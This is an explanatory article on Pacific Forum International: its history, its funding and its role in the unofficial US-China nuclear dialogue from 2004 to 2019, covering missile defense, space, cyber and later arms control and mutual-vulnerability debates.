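# Pacific Forum International's work on artificial intelligence, emerging technology and nuclear stability

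## Pacific Forum and the basic terms of nuclear stability

Pacific Forum International is a private, nonprofit foreign policy research institute in Honolulu, Hawaii. Its staff hold closed meetings for officials, military officers and scholars from across the Indo-Pacific, publish research on regional security, and run fellowships for younger specialists. From the mid-2000s until 2019, the institute helped run regular unofficial talks between Americans and Chinese on nuclear weapons. Much of its writing on technology and nuclear risk grew out of those talks, where participants discussed missile defense, space and cyber operations long before they discussed artificial intelligence.

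Lloyd "Joe" Vasey, a US Navy rear admiral, founded Pacific Forum. The institute's own history traces the idea to November 1943, when Japanese warships hunted Vasey's submarine for 36 hours and he vowed to look for better ways of settling disputes if he lived. In February 1975 nearly 50 people at a Honolulu symposium agreed to set up a private forum for the countries of the Pacific, and the institute incorporated some months later. In 1989 it merged with the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a large Washington think tank, but kept its own name, board and program and still raised its own money. Reports from those years therefore carry the name "Pacific Forum CSIS". One of them, *In Search of Organizing Principle* (2017) by Ralph Cossa, then the institute's president, describes the Forum as the center's "autonomous Asia-Pacific arm". The affiliation ended in 2018. Pacific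 Forum's *Annual Report 2019* (2020) gives its formal name since then as Pacific Forum International, though staff usually omit "International".

David Santoro, a specialist in deterrence and arms control, is Pacific Forum's sixth president. He was vice president and director for nuclear policy in 2020 and president by May 2022. He also co-organized the US-China dialogue and wrote or edited much of what the institute has published about it, so a good part of the record comes from one of its organizers.

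Nuclear weapons are only part of the institute's work. Pacific Forum's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists the nuclear work under "Risk Reduction, Non-Proliferation, and Energy", alongside program areas for defense, economic statecraft, foreign policy and next-generation training. Of the 21 events on its 2025 calendar, one was a US-China nuclear dialogue, held in Shanghai in June. The largest was the Honolulu Defense Forum, with more than 400 participants, a third of them from industry. The nuclear program's web page, *Risk Reduction, Non-Proliferation, and Energy*, groups nuclear deterrence with cyber, space and advanced conventional weapons. It doesn't include artificial intelligence in that list, but the annual report mentions it in the president's letter and under the defense program.

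### Who pays

The institute took in about $4.3 million in operating revenue in fiscal 2025 and spent about $4.1 million. According to Pacific Forum's *About Us*, the money comes from foundations, corporations, individuals and governments, and the institute does no classified or proprietary work.

Government money has mattered a great deal to the nuclear dialogues. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, a Pentagon body concerned with weapons of mass destruction, paid for nearly all of the US-China series. It also sponsored *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* (Santoro and Gromoll, 2020), which reviews the series after its suspension. Gromoll, a retired State Department official, took part in many of the rounds. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a private foundation, supported a Russia-US-China meeting in Vladivostok in 2018 and sponsored a US-Australia deterrence dialogue jointly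 with Australia's defense department. Carnegie is also the largest foundation donor, providing $1.3 million of the $1.7 million in grants recorded between 2020 and 2025, according to Grantable's *Pacific Forum International*, a profile drawn from US tax filings.

Government funding can also stop, as it did when a State Department review ended three projects in the institute's India program in 2025. Readers of a Pacific Forum paper on US nuclear policy should know that the US government is often both the sponsor and the intended audience, though this doesn't make a given finding wrong.

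### Whose views the publications carry

The institute has three publication series. The short commentaries, known for decades as PacNet and now as *The Pilot*, are open to outside writers and should offer analysis that ends in policy recommendations, according to Pacific Forum's *PacNet Submission Guidelines*. *Comparative Connections* follows relations between pairs of countries in the region. The long papers appear in *Issues & Insights*, and the *2022 Issues & Insights Index* explains the codes on their covers: SR for a special report, CR for a conference report and WP for a working paper. In 2025 the institute published 109 commentaries and 13 volumes of *Issues & Insights*.

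The front matter of Pacific Forum's *Issues & Insights* presents the series as peer-reviewed, but its guidelines suggest a lighter review than a journal's. The director for regional affairs makes the final decision, and the editors send a manuscript to outside readers only "in rare instances". A paper in the series is best read as its author's considered argument.

Pacific Forum "does not take institutional positions on policy issues", as Santoro told a congressional commission in his *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic Security Review Commission* (2019). Its standard disclaimer says that authors alone are responsible for what they write, and that the publications do not necessarily reflect the opinions of staff, donors or sponsors. In Santoro's edited volume *US-China Mutual Vulnerability* (2022), for example, one chapter argues that Washington should acknowledge that China can retaliate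 against it, and the next argues that it should not, so Pacific Forum could not hold both positions. Conference reports may not represent the participants' views either. Cossa's 2017 report was sent to the American participants to check for accuracy, but it is not a consensus document and gives only the chair's views.

The attribution of views is inconsistent in at least one case. The 2020 review opens by attributing its views to its two authors, but a few pages later it presents the verdict that the US-China dialogue was a "win-win" as the assessment of Pacific Forum and its partners. That verdict is about the value of a series of meetings that the institute itself ran, and it doesn't commit anyone to a nuclear policy.

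### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats classify talks by track. Track 1 is official negotiation or discussion between governments. Track 2 involves only non-officials, such as academics and policy analysts. In Track 1.5, officials and serving officers join the non-officials in a private capacity. Santoro and Gromoll warn that people often disagree over these definitions. Pacific Forum's own usage also varies. Its report on 2018 lists the US-China dialogue as track 2, while Santoro and Gromoll call it Track 1.5 because officials attended.

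The format is useful because participants attend in a private capacity. Organizers tell them that nobody will quote them by name, so an official can try out an idea, or admit that colleagues at home disagree, without binding a government. In the US-China case, it took three to five years before people trusted one another enough to depart from their prepared talking points. Tabletop exercises, in which small groups play out an imagined crisis, helped them speak even more freely. The Americans learned how Chinese specialists interpreted US weapons programs, and the Chinese could ask about US policy documents they had already seen.

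The same feature also limits the talks. Participants cannot promise anything on a government's behalf and may have little influence at home; one Chinese specialist told the Americans that Beijing "was not listening to us". In *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues*, written for another organization, the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, Santoro (2022) called the question of the talks' real effect on decisions "most certainly unanswerable". He added that decades of contact between American and Russian experts had not stopped relations between their governments from collapsing. The meetings are also off the record, so outsiders know them mainly through the organizers' reports, which are good evidence of what specialists said and worried about but much weaker evidence of what a government would do.

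### The vocabulary

Most of the other terms depend on strategic stability, which American specialists generally define as a condition in which neither side has a strong reason to use nuclear weapons first or to race for more of them. It combines crisis stability, meaning little pressure to strike early once a confrontation has begun, with arms-race stability, meaning little pressure to build more weapons in peacetime. As Santoro points out, the US government has never published an official definition. Chinese experts have used the term far more broadly, to describe the whole state of relations between the United States and China.

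A second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. When two states each have this capability, they are mutually vulnerable. Cossa records that American and Chinese participants in 2017 appeared to agree that stability, in the narrow nuclear sense, exists when both sides have forces that can survive an attack and still do significant damage. This does not require equal numbers of weapons. Santoro's 2022 volume cites estimates of 5,428 warheads for the United States and 350 for China, but many American strategists already regarded the two countries as mutually vulnerable. Whether a US president should say so publicly is contested.

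No first use is a pledge never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. China has long made this pledge, and *Next Steps for the US-China Strategic Nuclear Relationship* (Santoro, 2022) describes the policy behind it as a retaliatory-only strategy. The pledge states an intention and does not change the weapons themselves, so its value depends on whether the other side believes it.

Extended deterrence, often called a "nuclear umbrella," is a promise to defend allies, with nuclear weapons if necessary. Japan and South Korea rely on such a promise from the United States. It discourages attacks on them and gives them a reason not to build their own nuclear weapons. Cossa made the second point in an interview for Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *Pacific Forum marks 50 years of fostering diplomacy in the Indo-Pacific* (2025), warning that allies who lose faith in Washington might side with China or Russia,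 or build nuclear weapons themselves. Allies complicate deterrence between two nuclear powers because China, for example, can see a missile defense system that protects Japan or South Korea from North Korea as weakening its own ability to retaliate.

NC3 stands for nuclear command, control and communications. It consists of the sensors, networks, people and procedures through which leaders receive warning of an attack and give or withhold orders.

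### How many missiles get through

An example with hypothetical numbers shows how these terms relate to each other. Suppose the weaker of two states has 100 nuclear missiles. The stronger state strikes first and destroys 90. The weaker state launches the remaining ten. The stronger state's missile defenses can stop at most eight, so two get through.

| Illustrative case | Missiles at the start | Lost to the first strike | Lost to missile defense | Get through |
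|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 90 | 8 | 2 |
| Better sensors find more missiles | 100 | 95 | 5 | 0 |
| Better interceptors | 100 | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Better sensors, but twice the missiles | 200 | 190 | 8 | 2 |
| Weaker state fires before it is hit | 100 | 0 | 8 | 92 |

Small improvements in sensors or defenses can eliminate the weaker state's second-strike capability. If sensors let the stronger state find 92 missiles instead of 90, eight survive and the defenses stop all of them. Two more working interceptors would have the same effect. Neither improvement adds a nuclear weapon to the stronger state's arsenal, so someone who counts only warheads can miss a large shift in the balance.

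The weaker state has two obvious options. One is to build more missiles. If the stronger state's sensors find 95 percent of them, the weaker state needs 200 to get two through again. But if it has overestimated the sensors and they still find only 90 percent, 20 of the 200 survive and 12 get through. The stronger state then faces a worse threat than it did at the start and has a new reason to buy interceptors. Arms-race stability, one half of strategic stability, can fail this way even if neither side wants a war.

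The weaker state's other option is to fire sooner. If it expects to land two missiles if it waits, but 92 if it fires first, it will feel pressure to launch at the first sign of an attack, even a false one. The stronger state also has a reason to strike first, since it would then be hit by two missiles instead of 92. Specialists call this poor crisis stability. A weaker state that keeps a no-first-use pledge has given up the option in the last row of the table, so it depends even more on missiles that can survive by hiding, moving or going to sea.

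Real planners don't know any of these percentages with confidence, and that uncertainty can help keep the peace. A leader told that 90 missiles will probably be destroyed must still consider those that might survive, and the prospect of two nuclear warheads hitting two cities may be enough to deter an attack. The danger lies in what the weaker side believes about the future. Chinese participants in the dialogue described a sequence much like the one above, in which American nuclear and precision conventional strikes would come first and missile defenses would intercept whatever missiles were left, although Washington says those defenses are aimed at North Korea and Iran.

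The table also assumes that every surviving missile receives its launch order, which depends on NC3. Ten missiles that have lost contact with the leadership are as useless for retaliation as ten destroyed ones. An attack on radars or communications satellites could therefore look like the start of a nuclear strike, even if the attacker only wanted an advantage in a conventional war. Specialists call the result cross-domain escalation, in which a conflict spreads from one domain, such as space or cyber, to another, up to nuclear use. Proposals to use artificial intelligence in warning or decision-making also concern NC3.

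Confidence-building measures do not change any number in the table, but they lower the risk that one side misreads the other. Examples include hotlines, shared rules and advance notice of missile tests. These measures cannot restore a lost second-strike capability, though they may give a frightened government a reason to wait a few more minutes.

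## The US-China nuclear dialogue and its widening to space and cyber, 2004 to 2019

In 2004 the United States and China had no regular official talks on nuclear weapons, and several attempts to start them had already failed. Exchanges between their weapons laboratories, for example, had ended in 1998 amid American allegations of spying. The Pentagon began paying for unofficial talks, which US officials hoped would lead to official ones. Roberts (2020), in *Taking Stock*, counts 22 meetings up to 2019 and puts the total cost at about $5 million. No lasting official talks followed. The two defense ministries met once, in 2008, but a second session fell through after a US arms sale to Taiwan.

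The fullest history of the series is the November 2020 review by Santoro and Gromoll. It is an American insiders' account, based mainly on conference reports, several of which Santoro had helped write. The review can be checked against three of those reports, from 2015 and 2017, which were written soon after the meetings, although Santoro co-wrote two of them. Brad Roberts's volume is a better check because it includes chapters by two Chinese participants, the retired major general Yao Yunzhu and Li Bin, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing. However, Roberts, a former Pentagon official at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, attended most of the meetings.

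### How the meetings worked

Rounds alternated between Beijing and Hawaii, with one in Washington in March 2017. The Center for Strategic and International Studies ran the first few. Pacific Forum took over with the Naval Postgraduate School, a US Navy university, while the Defense Threat Reduction Agency continued to fund the talks. The main Chinese partner was the China Foundation for International and Strategic Studies, which has ties to the People's Liberation Army (PLA). A second partner, the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, has ties to the foreign ministry. Although the talks were unofficial, the State and Defense departments advised on timing, topics and American messages before each round and heard about the results afterwards.

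The Beijing meetings grew from 29 people in 2004 to more than 80, by Yao's count in Roberts's volume. In February 2015 the opening and closing speakers included Dennis Blair, a former US director of national intelligence, and Hu Side, a former head of the academy that designs China's nuclear weapons. The Second Artillery, which later became the Rocket Force, operated China's land-based nuclear missiles. Its officers missed the early rounds, and from 2009 they sat along the back wall and rarely spoke. Later they moved to the table and presented papers, which gave the Americans a rare chance to question them. The Hawaii meetings had a larger share of academics and left more time to discuss concepts and scenarios.

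The Chinese side at first vetoed crisis management as a topic. Santoro and Gromoll trace the reluctance to a belief that nobody can control a nuclear war once it starts. Chinese participants argued that if an attack threatened China's small nuclear force, China would have to fire everything it had left before losing it, so they saw little point in studying gradual escalation. The organizers got around this with tabletop exercises about fictitious countries, or about India and Pakistan, which let players discuss how putting nuclear forces on alert might tempt an opponent to strike first.

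Some questions remained too sensitive to answer directly. In an exercise about a collapse of the North Korean government, the Americans asked the Chinese team what China would do at a critical moment. The team replied by asking what the United States would recommend. Its members later explained that they had avoided the question because North Korea might learn they had discussed its collapse with Americans.

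### Agreeing on words

The two sides needed about four to five years to reach a working understanding of basic terms. "Deterrence" was the hardest, because to Chinese participants it suggested blackmail, or using threats to force someone to act. They looked alarmed when an American talked about wanting to "strengthen deterrence". Roberts recalls that they preferred to describe China's own strategy as counter-deterrence, meaning that the ability to retaliate neutralizes other countries' nuclear threats. "Strategic stability" also worried them, because it could mean freezing the existing distribution of power and holding China back.

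The work had some effect. After the August 2017 round in Beijing, *Check Your Expectations* (Cossa, Glosserman and Santoro 2017) reported that the Chinese had apparently "signed on" to the concept of strategic stability, and that many now used its narrow nuclear sense comfortably. Li's 2020 chapter supports this from the Chinese side, defining the term almost exactly as American specialists do. But American speakers were already warning in 2017 that the new Trump administration might abandon the phrase, and it soon did.

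### Vulnerability and first use

The main dispute persisted despite shared definitions. At almost every session Chinese participants asked whether the United States accepted mutual vulnerability, and they pressed it to pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. They suspected Washington of seeking "absolute security", a position from which it could threaten China without fearing retaliation.

Senior Americans readily agreed that the United States and China were already vulnerable to each other, but they refused to recommend that a president say so. They said Congress and the public would object, and allies such as Japan might doubt American protection. Roberts adds that Communist Party leaders could mistake the statement for appeasement and take more risks in a crisis. A Chinese speaker replied in August 2017 that silence was also harmful, because it suggested to Beijing that China must build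 more weapons to be taken seriously.

The Americans thought a no-first-use pledge would be impossible to verify and likely to frighten allies. Chinese participants defended their country's pledge but admitted that it was under strain. Some doubted that it could hold if precise conventional weapons were destroying China's nuclear forces. In 2008, Chinese participants told the Americans that, after a high-level review in Beijing, China had kept the pledge and decided to address the pledge's weaknesses by improving its nuclear force before enlarging it.

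Santoro and Gromoll call the Chinese case for an American pledge "muddled". They argue that China would need no ability to retaliate if the United States kept its promise, so a better explanation may be that Beijing wants to weaken US alliances. This argument is one of the clearest examples of the review's American viewpoint, since a state can reasonably want both a promise and protection in case the other side breaks it. Santoro and Gromoll also give another motive, China's fear that the United States would use low-yield nuclear weapons against Chinese conventional forces in a war over Taiwan.

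Cossa records that at the March 2017 round, an American suggested that Washington publicly promise not to undermine China's second-strike capability, while China accepted a smaller arsenal than the American one. Li proposed nearly the same exchange in 2020. Specialists on both sides therefore saw a possible deal, but the series ended without either government adopting it.

### Missile defense and the THAAD radar

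Missile defense troubled the Chinese side throughout the dialogue. American participants said that US defenses were meant for the small arsenals of North Korea and Iran and could not stop a large Russian or Chinese attack. Roberts explains that this failed to reassure anyone because China planned to retaliate with the few missiles that survived a first strike, which even a limited defense might stop. American participants also said that regional defenses would protect allies and US forces from missiles from any source, which in practice included Chinese ones.

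Chinese military participants judged the missile defenses by their potential capability. They argued that intentions can change quickly and that the United States could add interceptors or make a technical breakthrough. In 2011 they gave formal presentations on how American and Japanese ship-based interceptors might threaten China's long-range missiles. American experts considered the circumstances required for this extremely unlikely. One PLA participant said "We are not idiots" in dismissing the assurances about North Korea.

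The argument was most heated over Terminal High Altitude Area Defense, or THAAD, which the United States was deploying in South Korea in 2017. THAAD's interceptors are designed to hit missiles near the end of their flight, but Chinese participants worried more about its powerful radar. They feared that it could look deep into China, watch missile tests and give early warning when mobile missiles were launched. Early tracking gives other defenses more time to prepare, even if THAAD's own interceptors never fire. The Chinese participants also thought that the deployment would tie South Korea and Japan into a shared defense network, which might grow into an Asian version of NATO.

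Americans replied that the system's technical limits kept it from threatening China's deterrent, and that North Korea's growing missile force had made it necessary. They saw the complaints as largely political, and Cossa notes that a few Chinese participants acknowledged this. Beijing had also turned down official technical briefings. Chinese participants said a briefing would be pointless if Washington was unwilling to modify anything. They suggested that the United States put up a physical barrier to keep the radar from scanning toward China, use a weaker radar, or set public limits on future missile defenses in northeast Asia. They warned that without reassurance, China would improve and expand its nuclear forces.

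The unofficial talks did include one technical exchange, a THAAD briefing that the Chinese accepted. Their questions suggested that they had prepared carefully. They asked how quickly crews could re-orient the system when it was serving as a forward lookout rather than guiding its own interceptors, and how many batteries South Korea would need. But the briefing changed few minds. Lewis Dunn, an American participant writing in Roberts's volume, regrets that the two sides never followed such briefings with a joint study of missile defense.

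Discussion of THAAD then declined surprisingly fast. Chinese participants had denounced it repeatedly in March 2017, but in August Cossa and colleagues heard only a few scattered references to it. The broader disagreement over missile defense remained. Americans asked in August how much missile defense would be too much for Beijing, and the Chinese participants did not answer.

### Space, cyber and conventional weapons

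Chinese participants paid close attention to Stuxnet, a computer worm that reportedly wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment site. They called it an attack on a nuclear complex and a dangerous precedent. If code could damage nuclear equipment without an explosion, the two sides needed to know which attacks would justify which responses.

In one exchange, Chinese participants argued that China could calm a conflict by quickly destroying US satellites. They reasoned that US forces depended so heavily on satellites, even for conventional operations, that the United States would have to back down. The Americans called this a dangerous misconception and said such strikes would be highly escalatory and could, in some circumstances, justify a nuclear response. According to Santoro and Gromoll, the Chinese seemed incredulous, and both sides took these questions much more seriously afterwards.

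The review does not date the exchange or name the participants, and a remark in a closed meeting is not evidence of Chinese war plans or a statement of US policy. The exchange is still one of the most useful things in the review because it shows that each side was guessing how the other would react. A commander acting on the Chinese guess could have started a nuclear crisis while trying to end a conventional one.

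The report on the seventh Beijing round, dated January 2013, also covered a first China-US dialogue on space security. According to *US-China Strategic Nuclear Relations* (Cossa, Glosserman and Santoro, 2015), the participants agreed in February 2015 that the next round should go beyond nuclear weapons to missile defense, cyber, space and long-range conventional weapons. The conventional weapons included prompt global strike, a US effort to hit distant targets quickly without nuclear warheads. In June 2016 the group began drafting a memorandum on "rules of the road" for the nuclear, space and cyber domains.

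By March 2017 a whole session dealt with how these weapons affect one another. Participants worried about cyberattacks on nuclear forces and attacks on satellites that serve both nuclear and conventional missions. They also discussed conventional strikes on bases that hold both kinds of missile, where an attacker might accidentally destroy nuclear weapons. One idea was to place all such dual-use systems off limits in a conventional war, but that would encourage each country to protect more of its systems by making them dual-use. An American preferred to give nuclear weapons their own separate forces and command systems. China had little reason to agree. Roberts recalls that when Americans complained on another occasion about China basing nuclear and conventional missiles together, they were told that their concern had increased China's confidence in the practice.

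The August 2017 round produced more specific proposals:

| Domain | American suggestions | Chinese suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Space | A joint statement on the dangers of weapons that physically destroy satellites | Promises not to attack space assets or put weapons in space; a definition of dual-use space capabilities |
| Cyber | Talks on which targets should be off limits and how to stop an attack from spreading | An agreement not to attack critical infrastructure, once the two sides had defined it |

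The Americans rejected a promise never to strike satellites first because neither side would believe it. They thought a shared statement of the dangers might still ease the pressure to attack early. They reasoned that the first attack on satellites would scatter debris, invite retaliation and probably lead to war.

Santoro and Gromoll admit that the dialogue "only scratched the surface" of cross-domain escalation. Participants never settled what counts as a strategic attack, or whether a country attacked in space should respond only in space. Part of the problem was that few American experts had studied space and cyber conflict with China in particular, and Roberts found it hard to recruit them.

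Accounts of the dialogue say little about artificial intelligence. Santoro and Gromoll do not discuss it. In the August 2017 report, Cossa and colleagues summarize an American presentation that listed AI and autonomous systems among new forms of competition that could affect stability. Chinese speakers at the same round suggested reciprocal visits to inspect "supersonic weapons", probably meaning the much faster hypersonic missiles. Yao lists both AI and hypersonic weapons among the topics the two sides discussed. However, Li, whom the 2017 agenda lists as a speaker in the session on strategic stability, writes that technologies other than missile defense received "little or no attention". Both accounts could be accurate if speakers mentioned AI only in passing. The 2015 and 2017 reports contain no proposal about it.

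### Why the dialogue stopped

The Chinese side said in late summer 2018 that it was not ready to host that autumn's Beijing round. When the group met in Hawaii in May 2019 (June, according to Yao), no Rocket Force officers came. China did not commit to a Beijing round that autumn, though academics from both countries did meet there. The American sponsor set a deadline of March 2020 for rescheduling, then formally ended the series.

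Santoro and Gromoll write that the United States made this decision because China would not agree to official talks, had failed to host the Beijing rounds, and was sending less senior people. Roberts confirms all three reasons and adds others from inside Washington. Officials thought each meeting was producing fewer new insights. They had also warned for years that they might stop supporting the unofficial talks if China kept refusing official ones, and they now felt they had to carry out the threat. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency also wanted to spend scarce money on dialogues with allies and partners.

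Yao accepts that these were the reasons Washington gave, but her account starts earlier. She writes that the Chinese side had postponed the 2018 round because of new US sanctions on the PLA's equipment department and its chief. Visas became harder to get, and several Chinese participants faced harassment at American airports. Santoro and Gromoll mention sanctions and immigration problems only as possible explanations for the absence of Rocket Force officers. Both accounts can be true, since American restrictions probably made it harder for China to send senior people, and their absence then gave Washington a reason to stop funding the dialogue.

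They do not explain why China had refused official talks for more than a decade before that. Chinese participants said they expected pressure to reveal the size of their arsenal, and that secrecy protected a small force. They also did not want nuclear weapons to dominate the relationship, as they had between Washington and Moscow. Official talks were the main goal of the unofficial dialogue, but after a while some argued that it worked so well that official talks were unnecessary. In 2015, Cossa and colleagues heard senior Chinese participants doubt that officials could examine the issues in the same depth.

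### Was it useful?

The most common American objection was that China learned more. American participants explained missile defense, conventional strike programs and successive US nuclear policy reviews at length, while the Chinese said little about their own numbers or plans. Santoro and Gromoll reply that most of the American information was already public, whereas China publishes so much less that even a small disclosure was valuable. They call the dialogue a "win-win" because they conclude that China learned more but what the United States learned was more significant. Roberts also considers the series a success, but he leaves open who gained more. He notes that some American experts thought China did, and that they counted an ability to criticize US policy much more effectively among its gains.

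It is harder to show that either government used what it learned. Roberts writes that US policy did not adapt to the insights from the meetings. The Chinese Communist Party appears to have rejected its own specialists' unanimous advice to accept an American invitation to official talks. Santoro conceded in 2022 that without official talks there was no good way to measure the dialogue's effect on decisions, though he still thought both sides had benefited.

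China's later nuclear expansion offers a rough test of what the Americans had learned. As late as August 2017, Chinese participants said their country wanted only a "lean and effective" force and would not race to match the American arsenal. In June 2021, researchers published evidence of more than 100 new missile silos in western China, part of what Santoro calls a "crash nuclear build-up". The silos are hard to reconcile with those assurances, though they do not prove that China was seeking equal numbers. They are more consistent with other statements made in the same meetings, including repeated warnings that China would enlarge its force if US defenses improved, and that it could afford to.

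## Proposals for arms control, resumed talks and allied technology dialogues, 2019 to 2024

Americans and Chinese kept meeting for a while after the main dialogue faltered in 2019. On October 29 and 30 of that year, Pacific Forum and the China Foundation for International and Strategic Studies held an academic exchange in Beijing. Several Chinese experts argued that insulating the nuclear relationship from the wider rivalry should be "a joint Chinese-US goal". Others added that the two countries still shared interests, such as stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Some Americans agreed, but Santoro recalls that most US experts and officials already thought the idea unrealistic.

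Beijing kept refusing official talks while it moved toward a triad of land-, sea- and air-based nuclear weapons. Washington decided in 2018 to modify some of its submarine missiles and pursue a new nuclear cruise missile, mainly because of Russia but partly because of China. In 2019 it left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which had barred the United States and Russia from holding the kind of ground-launched missile that made up most of China's arsenal.

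The missile silos that researchers found in 2021 made insulation look still less likely. By 2022 the count had reached three new fields with as many as 360 silos, more than Russia operates, according to David Logan, a specialist on China's nuclear forces. The Pentagon expected China to have at least 1,000 warheads by 2030. Logan suggests several possible motives for the buildup, including fear of an American first strike, worsening relations and a desire for great-power status. He also notes that China's conventional missile launchers grew from about 120 to 560 between 2003 and 2021, while its nuclear launchers grew from 60 to 190, so the military had not simply shifted its reliance from conventional to nuclear weapons. The motive matters for policy because American restraint might reassure China if it fears for its deterrent, but would do little if it wants prestige.

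### Behavior before numbers

Logan's chapter appeared in *Next Steps for the US-China Strategic Nuclear Relationship*, which Pacific Forum published in October 2022. In the same volume, Gerald Brown sets out the institute's fullest arms control program of the period. He starts from economist Thomas Schelling's 1985 complaint that American and Soviet negotiators had become preoccupied with the number of weapons and forgotten their character. China had no reason to freeze its force at about a tenth of the American stockpile of 3,750 warheads. Brown therefore proposes to begin with behavior and the features of weapons that tempt a state to strike first.

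He draws several of his measures from other scholars:

| Measure | Danger it would reduce |
|---|---|
| Hotlines between political and military offices | Misreading an incident while it unfolds |
| Visits to missile defense sites, and a Chinese role in mock arms inspections | Suspicion of the other side's forces and of inspection itself |
| Separating parts of nuclear command from conventional command | A conventional attack that looks like the start of a nuclear one |
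| Clearer differences between nuclear and conventional versions of a missile | Destroying nuclear weapons by mistake |
| Talks on land-based missiles that carry several warheads | Pressure to fire first |
| A joint halt to making plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons | Uncertainty about how far an arsenal could grow |

Missiles with several warheads create pressure to strike first, because an attacker can destroy many warheads by hitting one target and the missiles' owner has more to lose by waiting. The United States now puts a single warhead on each of its land-based missiles, but China's new DF-41 may carry more. Brown thinks Beijing might refuse to limit such missiles and suggests at least discussing why they worry Americans.

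The proposals on command systems address a problem on both the US and Chinese sides. US nuclear and conventional forces share some communications links, so a conventional attack on those links could leave American leaders short of information when they needed to know whether a nuclear strike was coming. China's nuclear and conventional submarines appear to share command centers too, and China's DF-26 missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead.

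Brown insists that negotiators must deal with missile defense and nuclear weapons together. He accepts that China is rationally concerned about the survival of its force and that the United States needs protection from North Korea and Iran, but he rejects any one-sided American concession.

His program is detailed about warheads and command links but much less specific about newer technology. He says the two countries should explore "rules of the road" for cyber operations, space and hypersonic weapons, because modern forces increasingly combine them with nuclear arms. He lists these topics without drafting a rule for any of them, and he never mentions artificial intelligence.

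China's past agreements offer some support for starting with behavior. China and Russia have agreed to notify each other of missile launches and not to aim nuclear weapons at each other. China also accepts yearly inspections under an agreement with Russia and three Central Asian states on troops near their borders. However, China has never accepted a limit on its nuclear arsenal, and it has added conditions for joining reductions. In 1982 it asked Washington and Moscow to halve their forces first. By 1995 it also wanted them to give up short-range nuclear weapons and missile defenses.

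Verification is another obstacle. Americans tend to think that inspections build trust, while Chinese officials appear to think that trust must come before inspections. Brown also cites reports that American hotline calls have rung for hours in empty rooms. He therefore proposes first restarting unofficial talks while pressing for official ones. He finds it "almost ironic" that the earlier dialogue lost its funding for failing to produce official talks, since that left the two sides with even less contact.

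Logan advises Washington to keep seeking modest official channels on nuclear risk, and suggests that Russian experts with experience of unofficial talks could explain their value to Chinese colleagues. He also wants it to slow an arms race by not answering every Chinese weapon with an American one, because doing so could feed Chinese fears and take money from more useful conventional forces. To make escalation less likely, he recommends that American officials condemn Russia's nuclear threats over Ukraine and avoid making their own.

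Since 2009, the five nuclear-armed states recognized by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have met to discuss disarmament and nuclear risk. China hosted in 2019 and led work on a shared glossary. Heather Williams, another contributor, suggests that the group could discuss crisis communication and new military technologies, perhaps with rules for space modeled on the US-Soviet agreement to prevent incidents at sea. She wrote after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, however, and one of her scenarios was that the group would collapse.

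### The dispute over mutual vulnerability

Five months earlier, Pacific Forum had published *US-China Mutual Vulnerability*, which grew out of a year of workshops with American and allied strategists and one Chinese scholar. Santoro did not ask the contributors to agree on whether Washington should acknowledge mutual vulnerability. Acknowledging the condition means admitting that it exists, while accepting it also means not building forces that would take away the other side's confidence in its ability to retaliate.

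Roberts argues that the United States should accept China's ability to retaliate. He writes that no available technology can remove it, and that even perfect defenses against ballistic missiles would leave China other ways to deliver a nuclear weapon. Acceptance would also serve American interests, in his view, by easing the pressure on China to fire first in a crisis. He would still have Washington compete by keeping forces second to none, strengthening its protection of allies and preparing for the possibility that China will build beyond parity. But he would rule out missile defenses and long-range conventional weapons on a scale that, together, could deny China a second strike.

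Roberts does not want a president to just announce this, because the next president could withdraw the statement. He would rather let an understanding emerge from long, high-level talks, while Washington consults allies and Congress. He does not expect much gratitude from Beijing. An American assurance might have eased Chinese fears in 2001, when Washington announced that it would leave the treaty limiting missile defenses, but by 2022 China's leaders had settled views of American intentions. He sees the main benefit as being for the United States, which would finally know what it was competing for.

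Matthew Costlow, an American defense analyst, thinks the idea fails regardless of its benefits because nobody has defined vulnerability. He asks whether China would be satisfied if ten warheads could reach ten American cities, or would want 50 or 100. China might also want to be able to deliver that many after a massive American first strike, in which case US nuclear missiles, as well as interceptors, would count as a threat to the arrangement. Each government has a reason to choose a number that suits it, so Washington would say that the loss of one city is enough, and Beijing could insist on far more.

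Costlow also doubts that the American refusal to acknowledge mutual vulnerability caused China's build-up. The United States has refused to do so since China's first nuclear test in 1964, but the rapid growth is recent. Since the Cold War, Washington has cut its stockpile by more than 80 percent and kept no more than 44 interceptors to defend its territory. This is a fair objection to treating the refusal as the main cause, but it could still have played a smaller role if it worried Beijing more as American sensors and conventional weapons improved.

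He considers the drawbacks more certain. They include the objections from voters and allies that Americans had raised in the earlier dialogue, and he also expects Chinese diplomats to denounce any American weapon they dislike as a breach. He would rather use nuclear modernization to push Beijing toward talks, as he believes it pushed Moscow.

Roberts and Costlow reach different conclusions, but neither expects an American statement to stop the Chinese build-up, and both want dialogue to come before any declaration. They disagree mainly about forces. Roberts would stop trying to deny China a second-strike capability because he thinks the attempt cannot succeed. Costlow wants to protect weapons that could limit damage to the United States if deterrence failed, and he sees accepting vulnerability to a Chinese second strike as a threat to those weapons.

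Tong Zhao, who wrote the chapter on Chinese views, favors discussing vulnerability but supplies much of the evidence for Costlow's complaint about definitions. He cannot say whether Beijing would allow Washington to build defenses against North Korea. Some Chinese experts also expect an American commitment to include respect for China's "core interests", which could extend to Taiwan and the security of Communist Party rule. Unless the two governments settled these points, they would soon accuse each other of breaking the commitment. The Carnegie Endowment (2022), a Washington think tank, argued, however, that the concept could be useful even without a shared interpretation, provided that leaders accurately understood where they differed.

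Allied contributors were wary. Seong-ho Sheen wrote that South Korea would probably welcome an acknowledgment if it stabilized relations, while Rod Lyon warned from Australia that it might look like a reward for China's build-up. Masashi Murano reported growing unease in Japan about American protection. Japanese strategists feared that if nuclear war became unthinkable for both big powers, China might feel freer to use conventional force against its neighbors. Roberts took this fear seriously but replied that China's growing strength would create the problem whatever Washington said.

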